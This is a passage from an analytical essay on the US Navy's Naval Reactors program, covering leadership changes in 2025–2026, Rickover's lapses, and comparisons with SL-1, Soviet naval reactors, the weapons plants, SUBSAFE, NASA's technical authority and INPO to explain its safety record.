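Australia now provides money too. Houston told Fischer that Australia had contributed $2 billion to the American submarine industry, including more than $600 million to expand his program's infrastructure. An administration that wanted to shrink the program would now have to consider an ally as well as Congress.

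### The firings of 2025 and 2026

*Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command* (Randall, 2024) describes the ceremony at which Houston took over on January 10, 2024. Four of the officials above him took part or attended: the energy secretary, the Navy secretary, the head of the NNSA and the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Lisa Franchetti. All four had left office within 14 months. Three left when the Biden administration ended, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Franchetti in February 2025.

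The administration then fired its own Navy secretary, John Phelan, in April 2026. That month Houston, in his third year as director, testified to the Senate. He appears to have still held the job in early December 2026.

Replacing Phelan as Navy secretary took a long time. President Trump announced in September that he would nominate Hung Cao, according to *Trump to nominate Hung Cao as Navy secretary* (Ceder, 2026), and Cao was still acting secretary at his confirmation hearing in November. The under secretary's post, one level below, had no permanent holder either. When HII, which owns the Newport News shipyard, laid the keel of a new carrier on December 5, an official "performing the duties" of the under secretary spoke for the Navy.

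The eight-year term may have protected Houston, since firing him would have required two secretaries to agree and would have annoyed the program's supporters in Congress. But there is no public sign that anyone in the administration wanted him out, so the protection appears untested. Wolfe also finished his eight years during the same upheaval, though no comparable law protected him.

Houston was also useful to an administration that wanted more submarines, and he had a natural ally in the new Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, a nuclear submarine officer. The harder case would be a director who had to tell the president that a ship the president favored was unsafe.

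The effects on the staff are less clear. In February 2025 the NNSA dismissed many probationary employees, as many as 350 by some press accounts, and took most of them back within days. News coverage focused on people who worked on nuclear weapons, and it is unclear whether any of those dismissed worked for Naval Reactors. Losing probationary staff would have been especially awkward for that office, because it hires engineers straight from college and expects to keep them.

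It is also not publicly clear whether the government has reclassified any of the section heads at Naval Reactors, who are career staff. On the first day of his second term, Trump revived a plan to move civil servants who influence policy into a category with much weaker protection against dismissal. The section heads write binding technical standards, so someone could plausibly argue that they influence policy. Houston's April statement mentions neither the dismissals nor the reclassification, but an admiral is unlikely to criticize the administration in a budget request.

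If such a change reached headquarters, it could do more damage than the loss of a director. The law requires the director to have experience but does not require it of section heads. An engineer who can be fired for being inconvenient also has a reason to sign a letter instead of dissenting.

### Battleships and faster shipbuilding

At the end of 2025 the administration announced the Trump-class battleship, a new class of large warship. The first concept had gas turbines and diesel generators, but the Navy's latest 30-year shipbuilding plan made the ship nuclear-powered, according to Navy Lookout's *US Navy’s nuclear battleship plan raises questions for carriers, submarines and AUKUS* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Navy comes ‘full circle’ on nuclear power for next-generation battleship* (2026) reported that Caudle was "thrilled". He told reporters that giving up nuclear power on nearly all surface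 warships except carriers had been one of the Navy's largest mistakes, according to TWZ.

The Navy expects to power the battleship with the A1B reactor from the Ford-class carriers, so the program should not have to design a new one. But every extra ship needs components, fuel and trained operators. Navy Lookout argues that the reactor vendor, the shipyards and the specialist workforce were at their limit even before the battleship.

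The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for submarines in 1992 and has been drawing on its stock since. Houston told King that the stock would last into the 2050s, assuming one Columbia-class and two Virginia-class submarines a year plus the planned carriers. That estimate did not include battleships, which would use up the stock earlier unless the country starts enriching uranium for the Navy sooner.

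Trump also wants future Ford-class carriers to launch aircraft with steam catapults instead of electromagnetic ones. These would draw steam from the ship's nuclear plant, so the change would affect engineering that Naval Reactors oversees. At Cao's hearing, senators from both parties objected to the cost and the loss of capability, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A president can properly decide what a warship should do, and the director has authority over how its reactor plant does it safely, but the two are hard to separate when the request changes the plant.

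The Navy is trying to get submarines to sea faster. *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that the Navy reduced maintenance delays by 40% and returned or delivered ten submarines in 12 months. Newsroom America puts the remaining delay for fiscal year 2026 at about 780 days. Delays often come from missing parts or poor planning, so the Navy can cut them without taking less care.

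A new submarine normally returns to the shipyard after its first sea trials so that workers can fix whatever the trials revealed. The Navy came closer to lowering a standard in August 2026, when it waived this period for USS Massachusetts. Its press release cited the submarine's "superb material condition" (Seapower, *USS Massachusetts Ready for Fleet Tasking*, 2026), while its director of submarine programs called the waiver a "calculated risk" (Hill, *US Navy ditch SSN post-shakedown in 'calculated risk'*, 2026). There is no indication that the decision involved the reactor or overrode Naval Reactors. If the submarine was in such good condition, the yard period might have wasted months.

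Officials elsewhere in the NNSA talk about taking more risk. David Beck, who runs its weapons programs and had been in the job for about three months, told the April hearing that the agency was "accepting prudent risk" and cutting through burdensome regulations to build facilities faster. He has no authority over Houston, but both programs are part of the NNSA, and a new administrator could want both to accept more risk.

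Houston told King that Naval Reactors is moving its training from working reactors to full-scale replicas of a submarine's engine room, with real steam but no reactor. The first of a new set in Charleston will open in 2035. Houston expects the replicas to train sailors better, break down less often and handle many more students. In 2003 Bowman had made a point of sending headquarters engineers to an operating reactor, "not a simulation or a PowerPoint presentation".

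Houston may well be right, since instructors can stage faults on a replica that nobody would risk on a working reactor. King welcomed the idea and asked no follow-up question. But working reactors have been part of the training since the 1950s, and a director can largely replace them with replicas without changing the law.

### What long tenure cost

The clearest problems come from Rickover's last years. In 1985, three years after he left, a Navy inquiry found that General Dynamics, the owner of Electric Boat, had given him gifts worth $67,628 between 1961 and 1977, including jewelry for his wife and many trinkets. Navy Secretary John Lehman censured him and fined the company ten times the value of the gifts.

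Rickover admitted taking the gifts but maintained that they had never affected a decision. His record supports him, since he was one of General Dynamics's fiercest critics and fought its claims for hundreds of millions of dollars in cost overruns. If the company was trying to buy his goodwill, it got very little. Many of the trinkets also went to other people, including members of Congress. But this defense answers only the charge of corruption. For 16 years Rickover ignored rules in a way that would have ended another officer's career, and nobody with authority over him stopped it.

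Since then, directors' links with contractors have more often formed after retirement. Richardson sits on the board of BWXT, a supplier of naval reactors, according to BWXT's *Adm. John M. Richardson*, and Donald has chaired the board of HII. This is legal and common among retired admirals, and both companies gain people who understand nuclear safety. But because the industry has so few firms, the program's director spends years enforcing standards on possible future employers.

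The episode on USS La Jolla was more dangerous. On July 27, 1981, Rickover, then 81, was in charge of a crash back test during the new submarine's sea trials. In a crash back, a submarine goes from full speed ahead to full power astern. La Jolla sank well below its intended depth before the crew regained control. The Navy concluded that Rickover's actions and his failure to act in time had caused the incident.

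His defenders can point out that nobody was hurt, the reactor was not at fault, and sea trials are meant to push a ship hard. He had also gone on the first trials of almost every nuclear ship, sharing the risk of his work more than most officials do. Even so, the program tells its sailors to speak up when a senior person makes a mistake, which is very hard to do when that person has chosen every officer in the room.

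Critics also complain that Rickover's taste set the Navy's technology for a generation. He chose pressurized-water reactors and resisted most alternatives. The Soviet Union built the Alfa class, a small, highly automated submarine with a titanium hull and a liquid-metal reactor. It could outrun anything in the American fleet. The usual reply is that the Alfas were very hard to maintain, and the Soviet navy retired nearly all of them by the early 1990s.

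That reply is fair, but one bad alternative does not show that every alternative was bad. A better argument is that the program kept innovating within its chosen reactor type. Early submarines needed refueling every few years, whereas the Columbia class will have electric drive and a core meant to last the life of the ship. Development is slow, though, with about 17 years between the start of work on that class and the end of its reactor design.

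Having a long-serving director also protects against lapses less than one might expect. The falsified chemistry records on USS Hampton, the leak on USS Houston and the exam cheating at Charleston all appear to have begun under Donald, who served about eight years. Three cases are too few to show that he was to blame, and others in government still trusted his judgment. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates had Donald investigate the Air Force's handling of nuclear weapons components, and forced out that service's civilian and military heads after reading the report.

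The fixed term has dealt with the worst of these problems. No director since Rickover has served more than eight and a half years, so none has had the chance to grow old in the job or drive off every possible successor. But the program still depends on one person during each term, and a director's judgment could fail in, say, the second year, with six left to serve.

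## Which features explain the record?

Naval Reactors adopted most of its practices together and kept nearly all of them, so its history alone can't show which ones explain its safety record. Other programs had some of the same features but lacked others. Comparing these programs with Naval Reactors is a crude method, but it weakens several popular explanations.

### An Army reactor in Idaho

The closest comparison is SL-1, a small prototype power plant for remote Arctic bases. The AEC developed it for the Army through the same reactor division that contained Rickover's branch. It stood on the same Idaho testing site as the prototype of the Nautilus reactor.

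On the night of January 3, 1961, while the SL-1 reactor was shut down, three servicemen were reassembling the drives for its control rods, which absorb neutrons to hold back the chain reaction. The central rod apparently rose about 20 inches, power surged, and the explosion killed all three men. Nobody has established why the rod moved, but it may have stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard on it.

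The investigators' report, printed in the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), criticizes the managers more than the crew. The core had been losing boron, which absorbs neutrons as the control rods do, and the rods had often stuck. The investigators judged that a prudent operator would have stopped to find out why. Operators were used to rods sticking because of faulty seals, so they may not have noticed when the rods began to stick for another reason.

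Several organizations shared responsibility. The military crew ran the shifts without full training in reactor physics, and a contractor, Combustion Engineering, supplied the senior supervision. The AEC's Idaho office oversaw the contractor, and divisions in Washington were supposed to check on the Idaho office. The investigators thought that clearer assignments, or routine audits by people outside the operating organization, might have prevented the accident. Rickover's branch already had one person answerable for everything and sent its own engineers to examine crews.

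Rickover's office was stricter than the AEC normally was. The Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024) quotes a supervisor at another Idaho reactor who recalled that two-page procedures grew into thick books after the SL-1 accident.

However, SL-1 also had a dangerous design, because moving a single rod could start the chain reaction. The AEC ruled out such designs afterward. A mechanical stop on the central rod would have prevented this accident no matter how badly the AEC organized its supervision. The Army's reactors in Greenland and elsewhere performed well, according to the Idaho history, so SL-1 was the worst case in its program rather than a typical one.

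### The Soviet navy

Ølgaard's *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (1996) counts 16 accidents involving Soviet ship reactors in about 7,700 reactor-years, and none in about 3,600 American reactor-years. At the Soviet rate, the US Navy would have expected seven or eight accidents, with about a 1 in 1,800 chance of having none. Ølgaard warns that the Americans may have been better at avoiding publicity, but for that to explain the difference, they would have had to hide several ruined reactors.

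The Soviet accident count is uncertain too. *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov, 2003) reported that the accident records for 1961 to 1985 were still secret and that a journalist was preparing a court complaint about it.

Poor equipment accounts for many of the accidents. In nine cases a reactor lost its coolant or its cooling. Four of these involved reactors cooled by liquid metal, and the other five involved early submarines or the first nuclear icebreaker. Early Soviet ships had limited emergency cooling, or possibly none.

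The other large group of accidents is harder to blame on equipment. In five cases, a reactor that was supposed to be shut down started a chain reaction during refueling, repairs or tests, as at SL-1. Reistad and Ølgaard (2006), in *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants*, describe two that were almost identical. In 1965, workers had seated a reactor lid badly and had to lift it again with the control rods attached. They had misplaced the beam meant to limit the lift, so the rods rose too far. In August 1985, workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, made the same mistakes, and the explosion killed ten people. Any lessons the Soviet navy drew from the 1965 accident had either not reached these workers or not changed what they did.

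Soviet commanders could also overrule a technical warning. In May 1968 the submarine K-27 was due to have impurities cleaned from its liquid-metal coolant, but commanders sent it on an exercise over the crew's protests. The impurities blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events* lists nine deaths. An American captain with the same worry could have written directly to the director of Naval Reactors, who was outside the chain of command that sent ships to sea.

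The Soviet program also had long-serving leaders. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov commanded the navy from 1956 to 1985, and the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov was scientific head of the submarine reactor program for even longer. Continuity at the top clearly isn't enough to make a program safe. It may even have prolonged a risky policy, since Gorshkov wanted to catch up with the Americans quickly. *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* (Oxford University Press, 2014) argues that power was more dispersed in the American system, where admirals also had to deal with shipyards and Congress, and that this discouraged radical designs.

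### The weapons plants

The plants that made American nuclear weapons had a terrible environmental record under the same parent agencies as Naval Reactors, first the AEC and later the Energy Department. Like Naval Reactors, they were secret, relied on private contractors and largely regulated themselves for decades.

In December 1949 the Hanford site in Washington State deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment, roughly 100 times the amount released in the SL-1 accident. The public learned of it in 1986. About a third of Hanford's 177 underground waste tanks have leaked or probably leaked. Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made plutonium parts, had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. Federal agents raided the plant in 1989, and its contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

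Secrecy and self-regulation therefore can't explain Naval Reactors' good record. They don't guarantee a bad one either, since Congress's auditors found far fewer problems at the naval laboratories than at the weapons plants.

One likely reason for the difference is that weapons contractors could earn bonuses that mainly rewarded production, while the companies running Bettis and Knolls received a fixed fee. The weapons complex also had no office like Naval Reactors, with enough engineers to question its contractors' work in detail.

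The comparison isn't entirely fair to the weapons plants, because making plutonium produces huge volumes of liquid waste and running a sealed reactor does not. Naval Reactors also wasn't responsible for the waste from reprocessing the Navy's spent fuel. Until 1992, another part of the Energy Department dissolved that fuel in Idaho to recover its uranium.

The people at risk also differed. Families downwind of Hanford had no say in its work and did not know about the radioactive releases, whereas a submarine's crew sleeps near the reactor. But Soviet crews also slept near their reactors, so sharing the danger is not enough to ensure safety unless the people exposed can refuse it.

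### Destroyers and submarines in the same Navy

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. Two months later the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Neither ship had a reactor, but both had the same ranks, discipline and tradition of holding captains responsible as the Navy's nuclear-powered ships.

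Their crews were much less well prepared than a reactor crew. In 2003 the Navy had replaced a months-long classroom course for new surface officers with computer discs to study aboard ship, and later restored only part of it. By June 2017, according to GAO, 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired, more than five times the share two years earlier. Local commanders had approved plans that let the ships sail anyway. The surface fleet had no technical office that could keep a ship with an unready crew in port.

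John Richardson, who led the Navy at the time of the collisions, had been director of Naval Reactors until 2015. The surface fleet did not gain the program's standards under him, though two years may have been too short to change it. After the collisions, the Navy had the serving director of Naval Reactors, James Caldwell, review who should face discipline.

Nuclear submarines have had serious navigation accidents too. USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship in 2001, killing nine people, and USS Connecticut struck an undersea mountain in 2021. Naval Reactors had accepted and trained the officers on both submarines, but it doesn't oversee navigation. This is some evidence that careful selection alone doesn't produce a clean record, and that the routine around the reactor matters. But conditions at sea are less predictable than a reactor, so even a program as strict as Naval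 Reactors might not prevent every collision.

### Thresher and a second safety regime

On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the sinking. About 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints on the submarine were exposed to full sea pressure. During the last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. It found that 14 percent were substandard. If the tested joints were typical, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

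At least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. Ice then seems to have blocked the compressed-air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the ship.

In June 1963 the Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program that covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it recover from flooding. Officials certify each submarine's design, materials, construction and tests based on signed records of each piece of work, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. The Navy will not certify a submarine without those records, however well the shipyard did the job. Anyone who later opens a certified system has to document the repair and show that the system meets the standard again.

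SUBSAFE auditors examine a sample of the work on every new or overhauled submarine before its sea trials. They also audit shipyards, the fleet and Navy headquarters. Program managers, who are responsible for cost and schedule, are separate from the engineers who set the requirements and from the office that checks compliance. The first report of NASA's comparison with the Navy (NASA, 2002) listed this separate compliance checking among SUBSAFE's key features.

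The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) gave NASA similar advice after the loss of the space shuttle. It found that a submarine program manager could depart from a SUBSAFE requirement only if both the technical authority and the compliance office agreed. The compliance office therefore had something close to a veto, which the safety section at Naval Reactors lacks.

Sullivan reported that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and only one since. That was USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because losses had already slowed to three between 1946 and 1963, or about one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about ten more submarines by 2026, rather than one. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed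 but was able to surface and return to Guam.

SUBSAFE is the best evidence that designs other than mainstreamed safety work. It has lasted more than 60 years without Naval Reactors' legal protection, even though the Navy set it up by an internal letter and officers on ordinary tours of duty run it.

SUBSAFE's standards have slipped at times. In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy made the compliance office independent in 1985, during this period. Separate auditors evidently don't always prevent such a decline, but these auditors noticed it, and the Navy later told Congress about it. Naval Reactors doesn't appear to have published a similar account of a decline in its own standards.

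SUBSAFE is only a partly independent test, however. The Columbia investigators noted that it borrowed ideas from Naval Reactors, and Naval Reactors has trained the officers of the submarines it covers. Separate certification might work less well among people without that training.

The Columbia investigators thought it was important that, in both programs, the people who owned the technical requirements did not also manage cost and schedule. This is truer of SUBSAFE than of Naval Reactors, whose director also has to deliver reactors.

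### What lines up with the outcomes

The table compares the cases. Many of its entries are rough judgments, and it is easy to judge a program harshly after it has failed.

| Feature | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE | SL-1 | Soviet naval reactors | Weapons plants | Destroyers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical rules kept apart from cost and schedule | Mostly | Yes | No | Apparently not | No | No |
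| Regular expert audits from outside the unit | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Weak | Lapsed |
| Safety office able to block work | No | Nearly | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Thorough operator training | Yes | Yes | Partly | Uneven | Uneven | No |
| Cautious design | Yes | Yes, after 1963 | No | No | Mixed | Mixed |
| Long-serving head | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent outside regulator | No | No | No | No | Not until the 1980s | No |
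| Outcome | No reactor accident | No certified submarine lost | Three dead | 16 reactor accidents by one count | Widespread contamination | 17 dead |

Six cases are too few to measure how much each feature contributes, but they can show that a feature is not strictly necessary, if a program succeeded without it, or not sufficient, if a program failed with it. A long-serving head is neither necessary nor sufficient, because SUBSAFE succeeded without one and the Soviet navy failed with one. Neither a safety office with a veto nor an outside regulator is necessary. Any of these features could still reduce the risk.

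Four features appear in both successes and are mostly missing from the failures: technical rules kept apart from cost and schedule, outside audits, thorough training and cautious design. Because they appear together, the cases can't show whether all four matter or one explains most of the record. The two successes also involve the same submarines, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

### Design, money and luck

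Cautious design is the most serious alternative to safety culture as an explanation for the record. The US Navy gave up liquid-metal reactors after one submarine, while the Soviet navy kept using them. Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008), in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, credit the US Navy with a "platform strategy" of improving its attack submarines one module at a time. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* reports that people attribute the American record to standardized plants as well as good training, although the program has used many different designs.

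But the cautious designs were partly a result of the organization. Rickover could refuse a lighter or faster reactor because he had the technical authority and the support in Congress to withstand objections. Design also explains the maintenance accidents less well. SL-1 and the five Soviet reactors that started up by mistake were of several types, and in each case people were moving or testing parts of a shut-down reactor without adequate instruments to monitor it. American crews and shipyards have refueled and repaired naval reactors for decades without such an accident.

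Generous funding probably helped too. Rickover could stop work and rebuild equipment, and the Columbia investigators described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure. But two of the failures also had large budgets, and spent heavily on output. The weapons plants received billions of dollars, and the Soviet Union built more nuclear-powered ships than any other country. Money may be necessary for a safety regime like Naval Reactors', but it isn't enough if the people in charge spend it on going faster.

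Selection effects make all these lessons look firmer than they are. People study Naval Reactors because its record is clean and SL-1 because it exploded. Dozens of hazardous programs may have had strict procedures and still failed, or had lax ones and avoided accidents, without attracting much study. Luck alone is a poor explanation for the gap between the American and Soviet fleets' accident rates, but it could easily hide a smaller difference. The British and French navies had no reactor accidents in the 500 reactor-years that Ølgaard credits to them. At the Soviet rate, the expected number was only about one, so their clean record in that period is little evidence that they were safer.

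A milder selection effect arises when programs close after an accident and drop out of the comparison. The Army, however, kept testing reactors after the SL-1 accident and ended the work in 1965 because it wanted plants that were cheaper to build, according to the Idaho National Laboratory.

### Two theories of accidents

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether any organization can run a dangerous technology without a serious accident. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts coined the term "high reliability organization" in 1987, according to Talking About Organizations' *Culture and High Reliability*. They meant organizations that do complex, unforgiving work and have far fewer accidents than expected. The first three they studied were nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California, according to *Organizing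 for Reliability*.

The researchers mainly studied how carrier crews launch and land aircraft. The excerpt in Remembered Sky's *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* describes young, inexperienced crews and says half the officers leave each year. Yet the ships performed very well. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* found that even the lowest-ranking sailors could make important decisions. These findings are another reason to doubt that reliability always requires long careers, though constant practice may make up for turnover on a flight deck in a way it could not among reactor designers.

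Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that high-reliability theory recommends, including backup channels, authority for people close to the danger, constant training and learning from near misses. Naval Reactors has nearly all of them. Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender applied the theory to nuclear submarines in 1995 and argued that a shared culture partly replaces close supervision, so headquarters can set strict rules and still rely on a crew's judgment.

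Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is much more pessimistic. It identifies two dangerous properties of systems, which PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarizes as complexity and tight coupling. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody foresees, and a failure in a tightly coupled system spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear power plant, will eventually have a major accident whatever its managers do. Complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and Perrow doubted that an organization could combine the two.

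Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested the two theories on near misses with American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. Backup systems had sometimes created new dangers, and military organizations had protected their reputations by playing down their failures.

Naval Reactors' record fits high-reliability theory well, but it doesn't refute Perrow. An accident that is inevitable in the long run might still not happen in 7,700 reactor-years. Rickover's preference for simple plants with large margins also reduced the interactive complexity and tight coupling that worried Perrow, so Perrow's theory could explain much of the success. Sagan's work raises a more practical doubt about the record, because a closed organization with a reputation to protect has reasons to explain away its near misses. The exam cheating at Charleston shows that people in the program can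 hide failures for years.

Several engineers reject the terms of the debate. Carroll and coauthors (2015) argue that the two camps have talked past each other, partly because they confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers intended, but a system of reliable parts can still fail. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

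The loss of the submarine Thresher may be an example of reactor safety conflicting with crew safety. Shutting down the reactor protected it but left the submarine without the power it needed to climb. Critics have argued that the program's procedures made restarting too slow, and Naval Reactors later developed a faster restart. Everyone aboard died, but the program's safety record remained clean because the reactor had no accident.

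## What happened when others copied the model?

Governments and companies have borrowed from Naval Reactors several times, usually after an accident or a scandal. The nuclear utilities hired its people and imitated its inspections, and Australia is now sending sailors through its schools. NASA studied the program closely but mostly adopted something else. The NNSA resembles Naval Reactors only in parts of its legal form.

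### NASA studies the Navy

In August 2002 NASA and the Navy formed a team to compare how they kept their crews safe. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, was a former Secretary of the Navy. The team spent the rest of the year studying SUBSAFE, the Navy's program to prevent flooding in submarines, and held its first detailed meeting with Naval Reactors on January 30, 2003. Two days later the space shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its crew of seven. NASA suspended the exchange until mid-April and published its findings on Naval Reactors in July.

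A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's left wing 81.7 seconds after launch. Foam had been coming off for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave NASA's organization as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop work at the first sign of trouble, but the board found that engineers' worried emails never reached the managers running the mission and that the safety staff in the key meetings were largely silent.

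NASA had heard much of this before. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office that July without that authority, and the safety staff at the field centers still got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors criticized this in 1990, and reviews in 1999 and 2002 again found that the safety staff lacked independence.

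The Columbia investigators offered NASA three models: Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force before launch. They reported that 2.9 percent of the launches Aerospace checked had failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. Differences between the rockets may account for some of the gap.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board mainly recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. The authority would set the technical standards, and nobody else could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. That last condition makes the proposal closer to SUBSAFE than to Naval Reactors.

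A separate safety office could make the shuttle's own engineers feel less responsible, a danger Naval Reactors sees in any such office. In its *House Science Committee Hearing Charter* (2003), the House Committee on Science asked every witness at an October hearing, including Bowman, the director of Naval Reactors, to address this problem. John Barry, an Air Force general who had served on the Columbia board, argued elsewhere that the program manager would remain responsible for each launch, and that many launches would need no waiver. He expected the culture change to take years and to need strong leadership from the top.

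### NASA's two versions of technical authority

Representative Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the science committee, complained in September 2003 that NASA was promoting safety changes that did not seem to address any of the problems the Columbia investigators had found, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003). In October he said that NASA's first ideas for reorganizing "fall significantly short of the mark", SpaceNews reported.

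By April 2005 NASA had designated an independently funded authority to act as its engineering "conscience", according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005). The chief engineer gave "warrants" to individual experts, some for a system such as the orbiter and others for a technical discipline. NASA probably took this idea from the Navy's ship engineering command rather than from Naval Reactors, because the command already had a warrant program that the benchmarking team had planned to study.

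The warrants lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, moved the authority to the managers and chief engineers of NASA's existing engineering organizations. These managers and engineers had large staffs, but they also had other work to deliver.

| | Columbia board's proposal, 2003 | Warrant holders, 2005 | Revised version, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has technical authority | A separate engineering body | Experts named by the chief engineer | Existing engineering managers and project chief engineers |
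| Source of funds | Headquarters | A headquarters pool | Money independent of the projects |
| Who approves waivers | The new body alone | The warrant holder | The authority that owns the requirement |
| Who settles a dispute with the program | The new body, at least on waivers | Headquarters | The administrator, if lower levels can't agree |

The "golden rule" of the revised version is that projects don't check their own work (NASA, 2013). According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, this version carries out the board's recommendation and has three branches: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. NASA adopted independent funding and control of waivers. But the board had wanted a body that could verify for itself that a shuttle was ready, and the 2006 version left the final decision to the administrator, who was also responsible for getting shuttles launched.

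The first big test came in July 2006, with the second flight after Columbia. The shuttle program decided to launch, but the chief engineer and the safety chief objected because foam might still come off part of the tank. The dispute went to Griffin, who approved the launch, and the shuttle returned safely. In a NASA column, *From the Administrator* (posted online 2013), Griffin argued that such a big decision should be made at the top and that the process had worked well.

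Griffin had a reasonable case. The objectors had stated their concerns openly, which engineers had failed to do effectively in 2003, and a crew with a damaged shuttle could have waited at the space station for rescue. But the safe landing doesn't show that the risk was small. Naval Reactors would also have sent such a dispute to one person at the top, but its director must have technical experience in the program and usually stays for eight years. NASA's administrator normally changes with the president, and although Griffin was an aerospace engineer, nothing guarantees that the next administrator will be one.

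The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew, and retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

### A review, then Starliner

NASA reviewed the arrangement in 2017 to see whether it still met the Columbia board's intent. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that the review team first recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority. After comments from across the agency, the council in charge kept both the scope and the independent funding. It also told managers to explain more clearly how an engineer could take a dissent up the hierarchy, so 15 years after Columbia, at least some staff apparently still didn't know how. Still, the reform had lasted through three presidencies without a law like the one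 that protects Naval Reactors.

It did not prevent serious trouble with Starliner, a crew capsule that Boeing built for NASA under a fixed-price contract. In June 2024 several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station with two astronauts aboard, and for a time they could not fully control it. They docked safely, but NASA later decided that Starliner was too risky to carry them home and brought it back empty.

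In February 2026 NASA classified Starliner's Crew Flight Test as its most serious type of mishap. Administrator Jared Isaacman said that advocacy for the program had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and placed the crew at risk, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Aerospace America reported that NASA's desire to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns. In NASA's release, Isaacman pointed out that although Boeing built the capsule, NASA accepted it and launched two people on it.

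Part of the explanation goes back to the 1990s, when NASA handed much of the shuttle's daily work to a contractor. It moved from "oversight", in which it did many inspections itself, to "insight", which relied more on reviews and performance data. The Columbia investigators found that NASA had lost in-house engineering skill as a result. Isaacman said in 2026 that a hands-off approach to Starliner had left NASA without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently, and that the agency had applied insight and oversight inconsistently.

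NASA created a right to object but, unlike Naval Reactors, did not consistently maintain the in-house expertise that makes an objection convincing. Its safety system could evidently still block a plan, however. NASA refused to send the astronauts home on Starliner, even though the decision was very embarrassing and extended their stay in orbit from about a week to nine months.

### The nuclear utilities inspect each other

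The best-performing copy was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities set up in December 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. That October, a presidential commission had told the nuclear industry to set its own standards of excellence and make sure companies met them. INPO's first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral whom Rickover had chosen as the first captain of USS Nautilus. His successor, Zack Pate, had also been a nuclear submarine officer.

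Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard study of INPO. The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more bad accident, at anyone's plant, could turn the public against them all. Each company therefore had a stake in how its worst-run competitor behaved. Rees writes that many managers had run their reactors much like coal plants. INPO's naval veterans brought close attention to procedures, training and small faults.

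They also brought the habit of circulating bad news. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island knew, and 18 months later they made the same mistake when a similar valve stuck open. INPO began collecting reports of such events and sending the lessons to every plant.

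INPO's main tool is the peer inspection. About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people spends about two weeks at a plant, watching operators and maintenance crews at work. Naval Reactors examines its crews in a similar way. Some members of the team are on loan from other utilities, so they know the job and take ideas home. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the company's chief executive.

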